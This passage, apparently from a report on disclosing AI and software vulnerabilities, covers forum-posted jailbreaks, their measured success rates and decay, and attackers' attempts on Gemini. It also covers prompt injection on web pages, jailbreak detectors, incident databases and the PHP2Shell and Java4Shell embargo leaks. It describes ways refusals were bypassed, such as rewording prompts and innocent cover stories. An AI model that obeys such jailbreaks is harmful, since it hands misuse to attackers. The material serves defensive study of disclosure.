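The attackers in the decoy records rarely targeted the models themselves, but forum users discuss what a model can be made to do and post jailbreaks for others to copy. A jailbreak post is normally a level 4 report because it contains the full text that worked for somebody. Researchers can collect these texts, try them on later models and sometimes recognise one when an attacker pastes it in.

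### Who posts jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (2023) is the main early study and covers ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Another 28 kept refining and reposting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest of them shared 36 across three Discord servers in about eight months.

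Much of this material was poor. Commenters often discussed whether the prompt worked at all. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later checked this dataset's jailbreaks by hand and kept only about a third of the distinct ones. Many of the others were long role-playing stories written to get one kind of explicit scene from a weakly protected model, and nobody could reuse them for anything else.

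Jailbreaks have become a minor topic on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts by subject and found that the share about jailbreaks fell from 3.8% in March 2023 to 0.4%, or about one post every two days at the forum's average of 125 posts a day.

That is weak evidence that people jailbreak less. Dai and colleagues point out that people post what seems new to them, and that by 2025 jailbreaks no longer did. They also left out deleted or removed posts, which probably excludes more jailbreaks than recipes. Posters may also have moved to other sites. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found, whereas Reddit and Discord had supplied most of them before.

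Many people try to get round a refusal without meaning harm. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot at first refused to give, mostly out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. That figure could include people who simply asked again more politely.

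Most jailbreak attempts probably take little skill, too. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts looked much like ordinary chats. But the study identified the attempts with an automatic score for toxic language, which would count a crude joke and miss a polite request for something dangerous.

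These findings fit the assumption that another report about a famous chatbot gives attackers little new information. A post matters more if it describes an attack that works far better than what the average user would think of, as some posts did in 2023.

### How long a posted jailbreak works

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the eleven largest groups of similar prompts. They combined each one with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering, on subjects from malware to legal advice, and asked every question five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. They then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

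| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average posted jailbreak | Best posted jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the model freely answered many questions about law, money and politics. The March version answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity when asked directly and 51.7% with an average jailbreak.

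The earliest of these families appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. The jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one, but mostly failed on the November version. So OpenAI took between five and ten months to deal with the oldest family, roughly two to four times the 81 days that Chromium's developers needed for an average flaw. Shen and colleagues tested the versions that OpenAI supplied to developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had extra filters sooner.

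By November, pasting in a known jailbreak worked less well than asking the question directly. The model refused even simple arithmetic when the request included a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. The exact prompts people had posted became less effective, but the weakness remained. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the highest success rate went from 47.7% back up to 85.7%.

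The safeguard also worked less well on obscure prompts. Three jailbreaks from small families, two from Discord and one from a website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. This suggests that a jailbreak lasts longer if fewer people know about it. Some of the people sharing them evidently thought so too, as members of some Discord groups asked each other not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, whereas families that first appeared on Reddit or Discord usually reached the websites in 23 days.

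Once a jailbreak is popular, the company running the chatbot is likely to block it for everyone, so a serious attacker has a reason to avoid well-known ones.

More recent tests also show that older jailbreaks become less effective, though unevenly. *JailMeter* (2026) tested eleven published jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and counted only complete, concrete answers as successes. Success rates generally fell with each newer model in a family, but larger models were sometimes easier to exploit because they were better at carrying out elaborate instructions. The methods came from research papers, so the test is only indirect evidence about forum posts.

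*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a test of 73 jailbreaks, taken partly from Reddit, Discord and GitHub, on small models that anyone can download. About a quarter of the runs timed out. Among the rest, success rates varied widely between models. The jailbreaks succeeded in 49 of 53 runs on a small version of Google's Gemma 3, 36 of 52 on Meta's Llama 3.2 and 8 of 55 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

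The maker of a downloadable model cannot change the copies that people already have. Google can train the next Gemma to resist a posted jailbreak, but a company that built its customer service on an earlier copy may not know that the post exists.

### Attackers who copy public prompts

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examines the accounts of known government-backed groups from more than 20 countries that used Gemini, the company's AI assistant. It reports only "a handful" of cases in which somebody pasted in a public jailbreak and added a request, for example for malicious software. None of these attempts got past Gemini's safeguards. One group tried a public prompt, got part of what it wanted and was then refused. It tried a different public prompt to get a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and gave up after another refusal.

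The same groups were much more interested in public reports about ordinary software, and they used chatbots mainly to read those reports faster. APT42, the Iranian group that had looked up email addresses with language models, used Gemini mostly to research published vulnerabilities, and at one point asked for a list of the critical ones from 2023.

Attackers did better when they worked out their own approach. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that had broken into a computer and asked Gemini to find weaknesses in it. When Gemini refused, the group gave an innocent explanation, got useful help, and opened many later requests with the same kind of story. Google closed the accounts and trained its filters and the model to refuse such requests, but its analysts were still seeing cover stories in May 2026.

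This group seems to have learned by trial and error, as Swire would expect of attackers who can easily make repeated attempts, but Google's evidence doesn't rule out that it got the idea from a forum. An analyst can match a pasted prompt to its public source, as Bargury could match the tampered bug report at Cline to Khan's test copy. But an attacker who reads twenty jailbreaks, understands why they work and writes a new one leaves no copied text to match. The "handful" is therefore a minimum for attackers who used forums, and it consists mostly of the least skilled of them.

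There are other reasons to treat the number as a minimum. The analysts looked only at groups they had already identified, on one company's service. A hacker who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with anyone, and the tests on Gemma suggest that public jailbreaks work much better on such models. Google also has an interest in reporting that attempts on its product failed, although its later account of cover stories that succeeded makes its reporting more believable.

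Criminals who can't write a jailbreak can also pay someone else for one. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a maturing trade in AI tools for crime on English- and Russian-language forums, with subscriptions much like those for legitimate software. According to its February 2026 update, some sellers claim to have their own model but resell access to jailbroken commercial ones. These sellers have a reason to follow the forums closely and replace each jailbreak when it stops working. If they do, one skilled seller can use public posts to serve many customers who have never seen them, and blocking a single prompt disrupts the seller for a day or two.

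Attackers have also found a new use for old reports. WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws, collected more than 85,000 real cases between 2010 and 2016. Somebody has since condensed them into an add-on for Claude and put it on GitHub. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers experimenting with the add-on because a model given the old cases gets better at noticing similar mistakes in new code. Most of the original flaws must have disappeared years ago, but a report on a patched flaw can still teach a person or a model what kind of mistake to look for.

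Hackers' own forums contain few direct references to published flaws. Moreno-Vera (2024), in *Inferring Discussion Topics about Exploitation of Vulnerabilities from Underground Hacking Forums*, searched 54.5 million posts on 16 forums and found 4,098 that cited a CVE identifier, or about one in 13,000, covering 1,498 different flaws. The search missed posts that referred to a flaw only by a nickname or a link, so it is a poor measure of how much hackers read. Still, it suggests that researchers will seldom be able to use these forums to trace a report from publication to attack.

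### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Prompt injection is another trick that anyone can learn from public discussion and try. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for it in the October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then tested injections from real pages on different kinds of AI models.

| Type of model | Trials | Injection worked | Model detected it |
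|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Of the 5,200 trials, 81 (1.6%) worked. Like the hackers who pasted jailbreaks into Gemini, most people who plant hidden instructions seem to gain nothing. The rate is far below the 17.8% that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. Anthropic's attempts tested how far a capable attacker could get, while anyone may have written the text on the web pages.

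A prompt injection that succeeds 0.6% of the time could still be profitable for an attacker. If a thousand AI assistants read a page and each independently had that chance of obeying it, about six would, and the page costs its owner almost nothing. The chances probably aren't independent, though. More likely, badly written injections fail every time and a few good ones account for most of the successes.

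These pages also show how hard it is to connect public discussion with later misuse. The researchers looked for archived copies from three, six and twelve months earlier to find out how long each instruction had been there. Those copies can date an instruction, but they can't show where its writer got the idea. By 2025, a website owner could have picked it up from a news article, a forum, a research paper or a colleague.

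### What developers gain from the posts

Developers and researchers read the same forums, and they can use a posted jailbreak to test a model or to train a filter that catches it. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly such a filter goes out of date. They combined 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023 with 19,650 ordinary requests and trained a filter on the first month of data. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to new ones.

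Retraining a jailbreak detector every week reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed. With the detector set to wrongly block no more than one in a thousand ordinary requests, the version trained only on the first month missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained version missed 0.3%. The weekly training needed no new human work because the detector learned from its own labels for each week's requests, which worked as well as having people label everything.

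This also helps to explain why OpenAI's response in 2023 took months. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in defences can lag well behind the latest jailbreaks, while developers can update a small separate filter every week.

The result makes forum posts look less important to developers than one might expect. Piet and colleagues needed a good initial set of known jailbreaks, which they got from forums and a voting website. After that, the requests arriving at the service were enough. A company that runs a chatbot receives a copy of every jailbreak the first time somebody uses it there, so a public post gives the company a few days' warning at best, plus the comments on what works. By the earlier comparison between public and private reports, the post adds little to what the company could learn from its own logs.

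The experiment was easier for the detector than real attacks would be. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks combined random draws from only 76 texts with different harmful requests, so the same wording appeared repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. Shen and colleagues had shown that changing a few words can be very effective against a safeguard that recognizes the original. For completely new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues built a second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets harmful answers to unrelated questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some that the first method had missed.

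The posts are more useful to people who have no logs. The maker of a downloadable model doesn't see how people use it, and a small company that builds on somebody else's model may see only a few odd requests a year. If the invented travel company's rival reads the Reddit post with the refund email, it can try the email on its own assistant right away. Academic researchers depend almost entirely on public posts. The detector, the tests on small models and the 2023 measurements all used them, and Shen and colleagues released their whole collection so that others could do the same. The release also meant that attackers didn't have to collect the prompts themselves, though by then the latest GPT-3.5 blocked most of the prompts the researchers had tested.

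Vague complaints can also reveal a problem when there are enough of them. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and using it for mental health support began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method would have detected the increase in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Each post was at level 1 or not a complaint at all, and individually hardly any would have been useful to an attacker. The method looks for trends across many posts, so it would probably miss a single user who describes a new way to make an assistant pay out refunds.

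## Incident databases, staff complaints and leaks from private channels

Forum posts usually include the text that worked for somebody, but incident databases seldom do. Their editors summarise what journalists and others have already published, and most of the technical detail is lost in the process.

### What a database entry gives away

The AI Incident Database collects any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. In early 2025 it held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 outside reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. The editors can only be as precise as those reports. For example, several entries cover crashes of the same models of self-driving car, and the reports often lack the detail needed to distinguish their causes.

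Most entries are therefore at level 1 or 2, and the titles alone give a fair idea of the range. "Alexa Recommended Dangerous TikTok Challenge to Ten-Year-Old Girl" is level 1. Another title describes fraudulent prompts, sent through a dashboard, that led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether. It is level 2 because it identifies the point of entry. A third describes a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, so officials fined the wrong person. Nobody attacked the camera, but this title is close to level 4 because anyone could print a similar shirt.

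Two features of the database could make it more useful to attackers. First, it lists "issues" as well as incidents. Issues are harms that have not happened yet or that nobody has detected, and they may describe weaknesses that nobody has used. Second, the editors had added their best judgement of the technical cause to 188 incidents, with their level of confidence. This moves an entry towards level 3, but the editors infer the cause from public reports, and an attacker could do the same.

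The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that also draws on public reports. Since 2024, MITRE has run a scheme that instead accepts reports of AI incidents in confidence and passes anonymised versions to participants. Its entries can be more detailed because fewer people see them.

Entries also tend to appear late. By the time the Cline attack had an entry, the company had removed the flaw, and several security firms had described it at length. An attacker would have learned more from the firms' accounts. A database may be more useful in bulk, as the hackers experimenting with 85,000 old WooYun cases seem to think, but those cases were technical reports by the people who found the flaws. A few hundred summaries of news stories would teach a model much less about how to attack a system.

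### Should accidents and attacks go in the same database?

*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, argues that one form cannot serve for both safety and security incidents. The OECD's common reporting framework covers harms ranging from human rights violations to injuries by robots. Someone handling an attack needs different information, such as how easily a person could repeat it, how many people know the method and which other products share the weak component.

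The article gives the example of a camera system that fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human. This failure harms those people by accident. But a burglar might alter their face to cause the same failure in a home security camera, and the danger then depends on how difficult the disguise is and how many burglars know about it.

This leads the article to a rule that security specialists already follow. Defenders can discuss a weakness widely if it is widely known among attackers, but if very few people know about it, it is better to keep quiet until a fix is ready. The earlier table of attack rates supports the same rule. In *Incident reporting for AI safety*, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues likewise warn against sharing active security threats before they are fixed.

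The rule is sound as far as it goes, but applying it requires knowing how many attackers already know a trick, and people rarely have that number because nobody counts them. In the PHP2Shell case below, a hundred well-informed companies failed to agree on whether there were any. The rule also doesn't cover a weakness in a model that may never have a complete fix, because "until systems can be patched" could then mean forever.

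The article's practical proposal is easier to accept. Databases could add fields that apply only to attacks, or flag attacks and handle them in a separate process, with a clear way to move cases between the two processes. Being able to move cases matters for incidents like the traffic camera, which an editor would reasonably file as an accident. Only somebody thinking like an attacker would notice that the title should perhaps have been vaguer.

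### What staff complaints reveal

Employees know about weaknesses that outsiders can't easily find by probing, such as the nights when nobody at the invented travel company reviews refunds. In a real case from 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, complained to American regulators that about half of the company's employees had access to its live systems and that many of its servers ran outdated software. Twitter disputed his account. Zatko had sent the complaint to government agencies, but news organisations soon published a redacted copy.

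That complaint was at level 2. It contained no way into Twitter, but it suggested that deceiving almost any employee might give an attacker extensive access. That information helps an attacker choose between targeting the software and targeting the staff.

A bitter review on a job site may also show which team the writer works in, who manages them and how little they earn. An attacker could use this to impersonate a colleague or to identify staff who might accept a bribe. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support agents to hand over customers' data. Job reviews could have helped the criminals choose whom to approach, but the case is not evidence that they used them.

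The company can fix unreviewed refunds in a day, but attackers can use a list of unhappy employees for as long as those employees stay at the company and remain unhappy. Removing names from a complaint therefore protects against part of the danger and makes the problem almost no harder to fix.

Whistleblower rules try to give staff a way to report problems before posting them online. The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law inside their organisation or to an authority. It protects public disclosure mainly when earlier reports brought no proper action or the danger is imminent, much like coordinated disclosure with a deadline. A 2025 California law protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither law would help the travel company's employee much, because the complaint involves no catastrophic risk and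 possibly no breach of EU law.

In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for something broader, an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and independent experts. They wanted to remain free to speak publicly until such a channel existed. Confidentiality may also improve the reports. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a proposal for reporting near misses in AI, according to which people will explain why something failed and admit human mistakes only if nobody can identify them. Those explanations are level 3 material that a public complaint would often leave out.

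Private reports help only if the people who receive them act on them. The travel company's management had known since spring, and Cline ignored Khan for 39 days. The developers of PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, took a flaw seriously but left it unfixed for two years.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws that could let a person without a password run code on a web server. In 2024, a PHP developer fixing a problem found by an outside audit noticed signs of the deeper memory problem behind one of them. The security team suspected that it could be exploited but found no way to do it. Every fix they drafted would have broken something else, and the team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose one. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, called the delay a "structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security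 Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. The Foundation then made fixing the problem its top priority. The team had made no decision in the two years after a private warning about the cause, but the working attack led to a release in ten weeks.

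Three teams found the same flaw within two weeks, so the old rediscovery rates of 6% to 13% also look low for a prominent target in 2026. This is only one case, though, and all three teams were using AI tools on the same famous program in the same summer.

The secret held for most of those ten weeks. According to Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software supplier Chainguard, one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard's staff used an AI model and a basic prompt to find the same problem. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives Lorenc's account and the objections to it. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) concludes that a "hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Moussouris helped to coordinate the first disclosure on this scale, in 2008.

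This is better evidence of how much a rumour can help than Madhavapeddy's test on cohttp, where the hint named the kind of flaw and the code that contained it. Chainguard apparently knew only the name of the language. But Lorenc was defending a controversial decision, partly by pointing to how easily his staff had found the flaw. Nobody knows whether the same prompt would have worked a month earlier. Since three other teams had found the flaw without a hint, it probably would have, and the hint mainly gave Chainguard a reason to look that night.

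The rest came out within a day.

| Time in October (UTC) | What got out | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| 20th, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers, with severity scores | 1 |
| 20th, later | PHP's notice that it would release fixes on the 21st instead of the 22nd | 1 |
| Half an hour after that | A video of a working attack, which Calif posted by mistake | 1, with proof that an attack exists |
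| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard's ready-to-run software packages with the fix inside | 3, for anyone who compares versions |
| 21st, 14:00 | The official release and technical details | 3 |

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) traces the identifiers to a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News by someone who apparently didn't know about the embargo. In the same week, somebody posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

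For 23 hours, it was public knowledge that PHP had two critical flaws, but almost nobody could install a fix. This is the worst combination in the earlier formula, because the attack rate rises while the window gets no shorter, though here it was brief. The warning still helped defenders somewhat. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version.

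Most of the anger was directed at Chainguard, which had received the patch under the embargo and shipped it more than six hours early, while other distributors were still preparing theirs. Lorenc said that several security companies in the group had confirmed attacks in the wild, which under the usual guidelines justifies early release. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, replied that the group's Slack channel had recorded only probing and failed attempts to exploit the flaws. Barnes sides with Adermann, because somebody is always probing, and no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

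InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. The leak on 20 October cannot have caused that attempt. Someone may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from one of the companies that already knew, and an isolated attempt doesn't show that they had a working attack. Lorenc and Adermann may well have been describing the same evidence.

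Chainguard's decision was still hard to justify. Anyone could use its fixed packages, but most PHP users get their software elsewhere and gained nothing from those six hours, while attackers had a patch to study. In the experiment by Wijayadi and colleagues, the best agent spent about two hours on each flaw when it had the old and new programs to compare. Six hours would be plenty for a prepared attacker, although there is no record of anyone using them that way.

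### Java4Shell

Four weeks later it happened again to Calif, this time with a flaw in Java, another widely used language. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a Calif researcher had found the flaw in about an hour with OpenAI's coding tool, for under $200. According to *This Week In Security* (Kershaw, 2026), Calif announced on 17 November that it was publishing early because the flaw had leaked, and fixes came out that afternoon.

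Accounts of the leak differ. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, a security specialist at Semgrep who goes by Space Rogue (2026) complained that day about a company that had published a blog post some six hours early, before the maker's patch. Space Rogue doesn't name the flaw, but the date and circumstances fit Java4Shell. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, puts more of the blame on the habit of teasing such discoveries in advance, which makes them look like marketing. The two explanations are compatible, since a teaser alerts competitors to a story they could publish first.

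Security companies, unlike forum users, benefit commercially from publicity. This gives them a reason to break embargoes that has nothing to do with protecting anyone, and that incentive is probably a bigger weakness of private disclosure than malice.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that by 19 November several companies had seen attempts to exploit the Java flaw, but nobody had confirmed a success. The flaw affects only certain processors, and an attacker who wants control of a server has to tailor the attack to each product. Calif also withheld the instructions for particular products until users had time to update. For these reasons, Condon of VulnCheck expected no wide exploitation. But VulnCheck had a complete exploit ready for its paying customers by the evening of 17 November, the day Calif published, so withholding the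 instructions probably delayed skilled attackers less than others.

### Why large embargoes leak

Close to 100 companies were working under the PHP embargo, according to Adermann. If each had a 1% chance of leaking something, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten companies it would be just under 10%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how careful each member of a large group has to be for the group to keep a secret.

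AI tools enlarge the group that has to keep a flaw secret, because more people find the flaw independently and each of them has to join. Moussouris compares PHP2Shell with the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the internet's address system. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and the patches were hard to interpret, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. In 2018, the embargo on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown ended six days early, after months of work, because reporters and outsiders were piecing the story together.

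These embargoes were still mostly effective. The PHP team had about 70 days of near-silence to write a difficult fix, though it lost the last two days. Full disclosure on 11 August would have exposed every PHP site for all of that time, and might have led to a faster but worse patch.

### Stolen bug records

A leak is visible and people respond to it quickly, but a thief who copies an AI developer's private records can use them for months before anyone notices.

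Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced in September 2015 that an attacker had stolen information from its bug tracker. The attacker got in through the account of a privileged user, who had used the same password on another website that was breached. The attacker had access from at least September 2014 and viewed about 185 private records, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of these in the released browser by the time the attacker saw them. Of the other ten, seven stayed open for up to 36 days, and three for between 131 and 335 days. Mozilla believed that the attacker used one of the ten against visitors to a Russian news site, but had no data showing that the attacker used any of the others.

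Reuters reported in 2017, citing former employees, that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of software flaws in 2013.

A store like Mozilla's is clearly more useful than any public report to an attacker who can get in. Somebody has already confirmed the flaws and ranked them by severity, often with the steps to reproduce them, so much of the material is at level 4, and users don't know that they should protect themselves. But very few attackers ever get in, while anyone can read an advisory, so secrecy can still lead to fewer attacks overall. It very probably did in the Mozilla case, since publishing the ten unfixed flaws would have revealed them to everybody.

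The number of unfixed flaws a software maker has on file is roughly the number of valid reports it receives each month multiplied by the months it takes to fix one. A maker that receives 30 valid reports a month and takes 81 days to fix each, the average for Chromium, has about 80 unfixed flaws on file. If AI tools double the reports and each fix still takes 81 days, it has about 160. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, so the records of a few large companies may now be far more useful to a thief than Mozilla's were. Some of the reports would be useless, though. Since July, the PHP team has published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A thief who stole the reports before the team had sorted them would have to sort them himself.

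AI companies also keep records of weaknesses in their models, such as the successful injections that OpenAI's automated attacker produces against its browser agent. These records may always include unfixed weaknesses, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. At the travel company, a stolen memo revealing that nobody reviews refunds at night would stop being useful once somebody held those refunds until morning, but a stolen folder of emails that fool the assistant could stay useful for as long as the company kept the same model.

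## Ways to publish failures and what each costs

Someone who finds a failure in an AI product has to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. Many makers limit this choice by having no private channel for reports or by excluding the kind of failure the person has found.

### What AI vendors accept today

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner, accept vulnerability reports from outsiders. They found no policy, form or security address for 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Companies that build their own models did better: 8% lacked a reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI.

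The policies name particular AI failures, either as valid reports or as exclusions.

| Failure | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on very few policies, because each is a share of only the policy entries that mention a given failure. The 27% is three of eleven, and would rise to 36% if one more company changed its policy. For hallucinations, the study's introduction gives 17%, but its results and conclusion give 14%, which matches the count of one in seven.

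A company that excludes AI problems from its policy may still accept reports of them. Eight companies sent people with AI problems to a separate address or form that pays no reward. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVE identifiers but asks people to report them through other channels. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks are that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible. That seems fair for a chatbot, but much less so for an assistant that can spend a company's money. A policy that doesn't mention AI is ambiguous too. The coding assistant Cursor had such a policy, yet its makers fixed a flaw in which a prompt injection made the assistant run an attacker's code.

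Few of the policies also accept reports of toxic content or of false or misleading information, though these made up 47% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined. Someone with such a complaint will probably post it on a forum, where nobody controls how much it reveals. The sample leaves out small firms that add a chatbot to an existing business, such as the invented travel company. A preliminary look suggested that these firms had not yet written policies on AI failures.

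Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, who gave the spam filter example, propose a process for failures of this kind. Makers would publish fuller documentation of what a model should do, so that people who find failures could show where the model departs from it. More kinds of failure would become reportable as people put the model to new uses. Software would check incoming reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The panel matters most when a maker dismisses a report as expected behaviour, one of the most common reasons for exclusion in the vendor study.

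Other researchers want standard report forms, legal protection for finders, and relays that pass a report to the other companies in a supply chain. Legal protection is the most advanced of these. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include some promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of those that don't mention it. A relay would warn the travel company's rival about a trick that works on both assistants, but it would also leak, as any large embargo does.

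### Fix first and publish later

Most software makers prefer coordinated disclosure. It fails when the maker never fixes the flaw, or when an attacker finds it before the fix.

Publication deadlines are meant to deal with slow makers. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact a maker. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline for flaws the company finds in other people's software, because the company expects AI to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. By November 2026, Kershaw was writing about shrinking deadlines.

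Faster rediscovery is a good reason to shorten disclosure deadlines. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each week of finding a secret flaw. The chance of discovery is then 23% over 90 days and 8% over 30 days. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, those chances rise to 74% and 36%. Both weekly rates are invented, but three teams found the same PHP flaw within two weeks, so the higher one isn't absurd for a famous program. But a shorter deadline doesn't make the flaw easier to fix. The PHP developers needed ten weeks after they received the working attack, so a 45-day deadline would have exposed the flaw almost four weeks before the fix.

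On the day PHP released its fix, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once, with no fixed deadline. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents the process as a lesson from the two-month PHP response, and Zorz (2026) summarises its five stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

1. The software's maintainers, the finders and their technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also point AI models at the fix to look for ways around it.
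2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a workaround, and a security company might write firewall rules that block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which could be signs of an attack to look for in its logs or as much as a working exploit. The maintainers choose the early recipients by their role in protecting others, how much time they need, and whether they can keep a secret. They would revisit the timetable if attackers used the flaw, it leaked, a public code change revealed it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

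Telling people in stages should reduce leaks. Suppose each company that knows has a 1% chance of leaking per month. If 100 companies know for two months, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If 20 know for two months and the other 80 for the last three days, the chance is 38%. The PHP embargo held until its last two days, about when a leak would be expected under a staged plan.

Under the plan, the travel company would be among the last to hear, and a small group would decide who deserves early warning. Governments would hear before many of the operators, and some governments keep flaws secret to use them for spying. OpenAI asks for advice on how long the secret phase should last and how to weigh the benefit of early warnings against the risk of leaks.

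Some developers, including Madhavapeddy, think embargoes are outdated. One alternative is getting fixes to users faster. Google can deliver small updates straight to Chrome users, giving that priority over the fix in the public code. A volunteer project usually can't, since it doesn't control the computers that run its software. Madhavapeddy also thinks maintainers' time to check, fix and release is now the scarce resource, so a replacement for embargoes would have to include help with that work.

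OpenAI has suggested a more drastic replacement: constantly scanning the whole internet and either alerting the owners of vulnerable sites or patching the sites automatically. This would greatly shorten the time that sites stay vulnerable. But patching would mean running code on other people's servers, and a faulty patch could break thousands of them within hours.

### Announce a flaw without the details

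In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing, about a week after reporting a flaw, the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. This lets companies that build on the product prepare for the fix and makes it harder for the maker to neglect the report. PHP's notice that its release would come a day early similarly let operators arrange for staff to be at work.

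The objection to publishing only a name is that it may now be enough for an attacker with a good model to find the flaw, especially if it names something small. OpenAI warns in its plan that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and the staff at Chainguard apparently needed only the name of a language and one evening. A notice about one small library narrows the search to code that an agent can read in minutes. An announcement that Windows has a flaw would give an attacker almost no help, because the agents that searched the core of Windows missed about three quarters of the flaws that Microsoft went on to fix.

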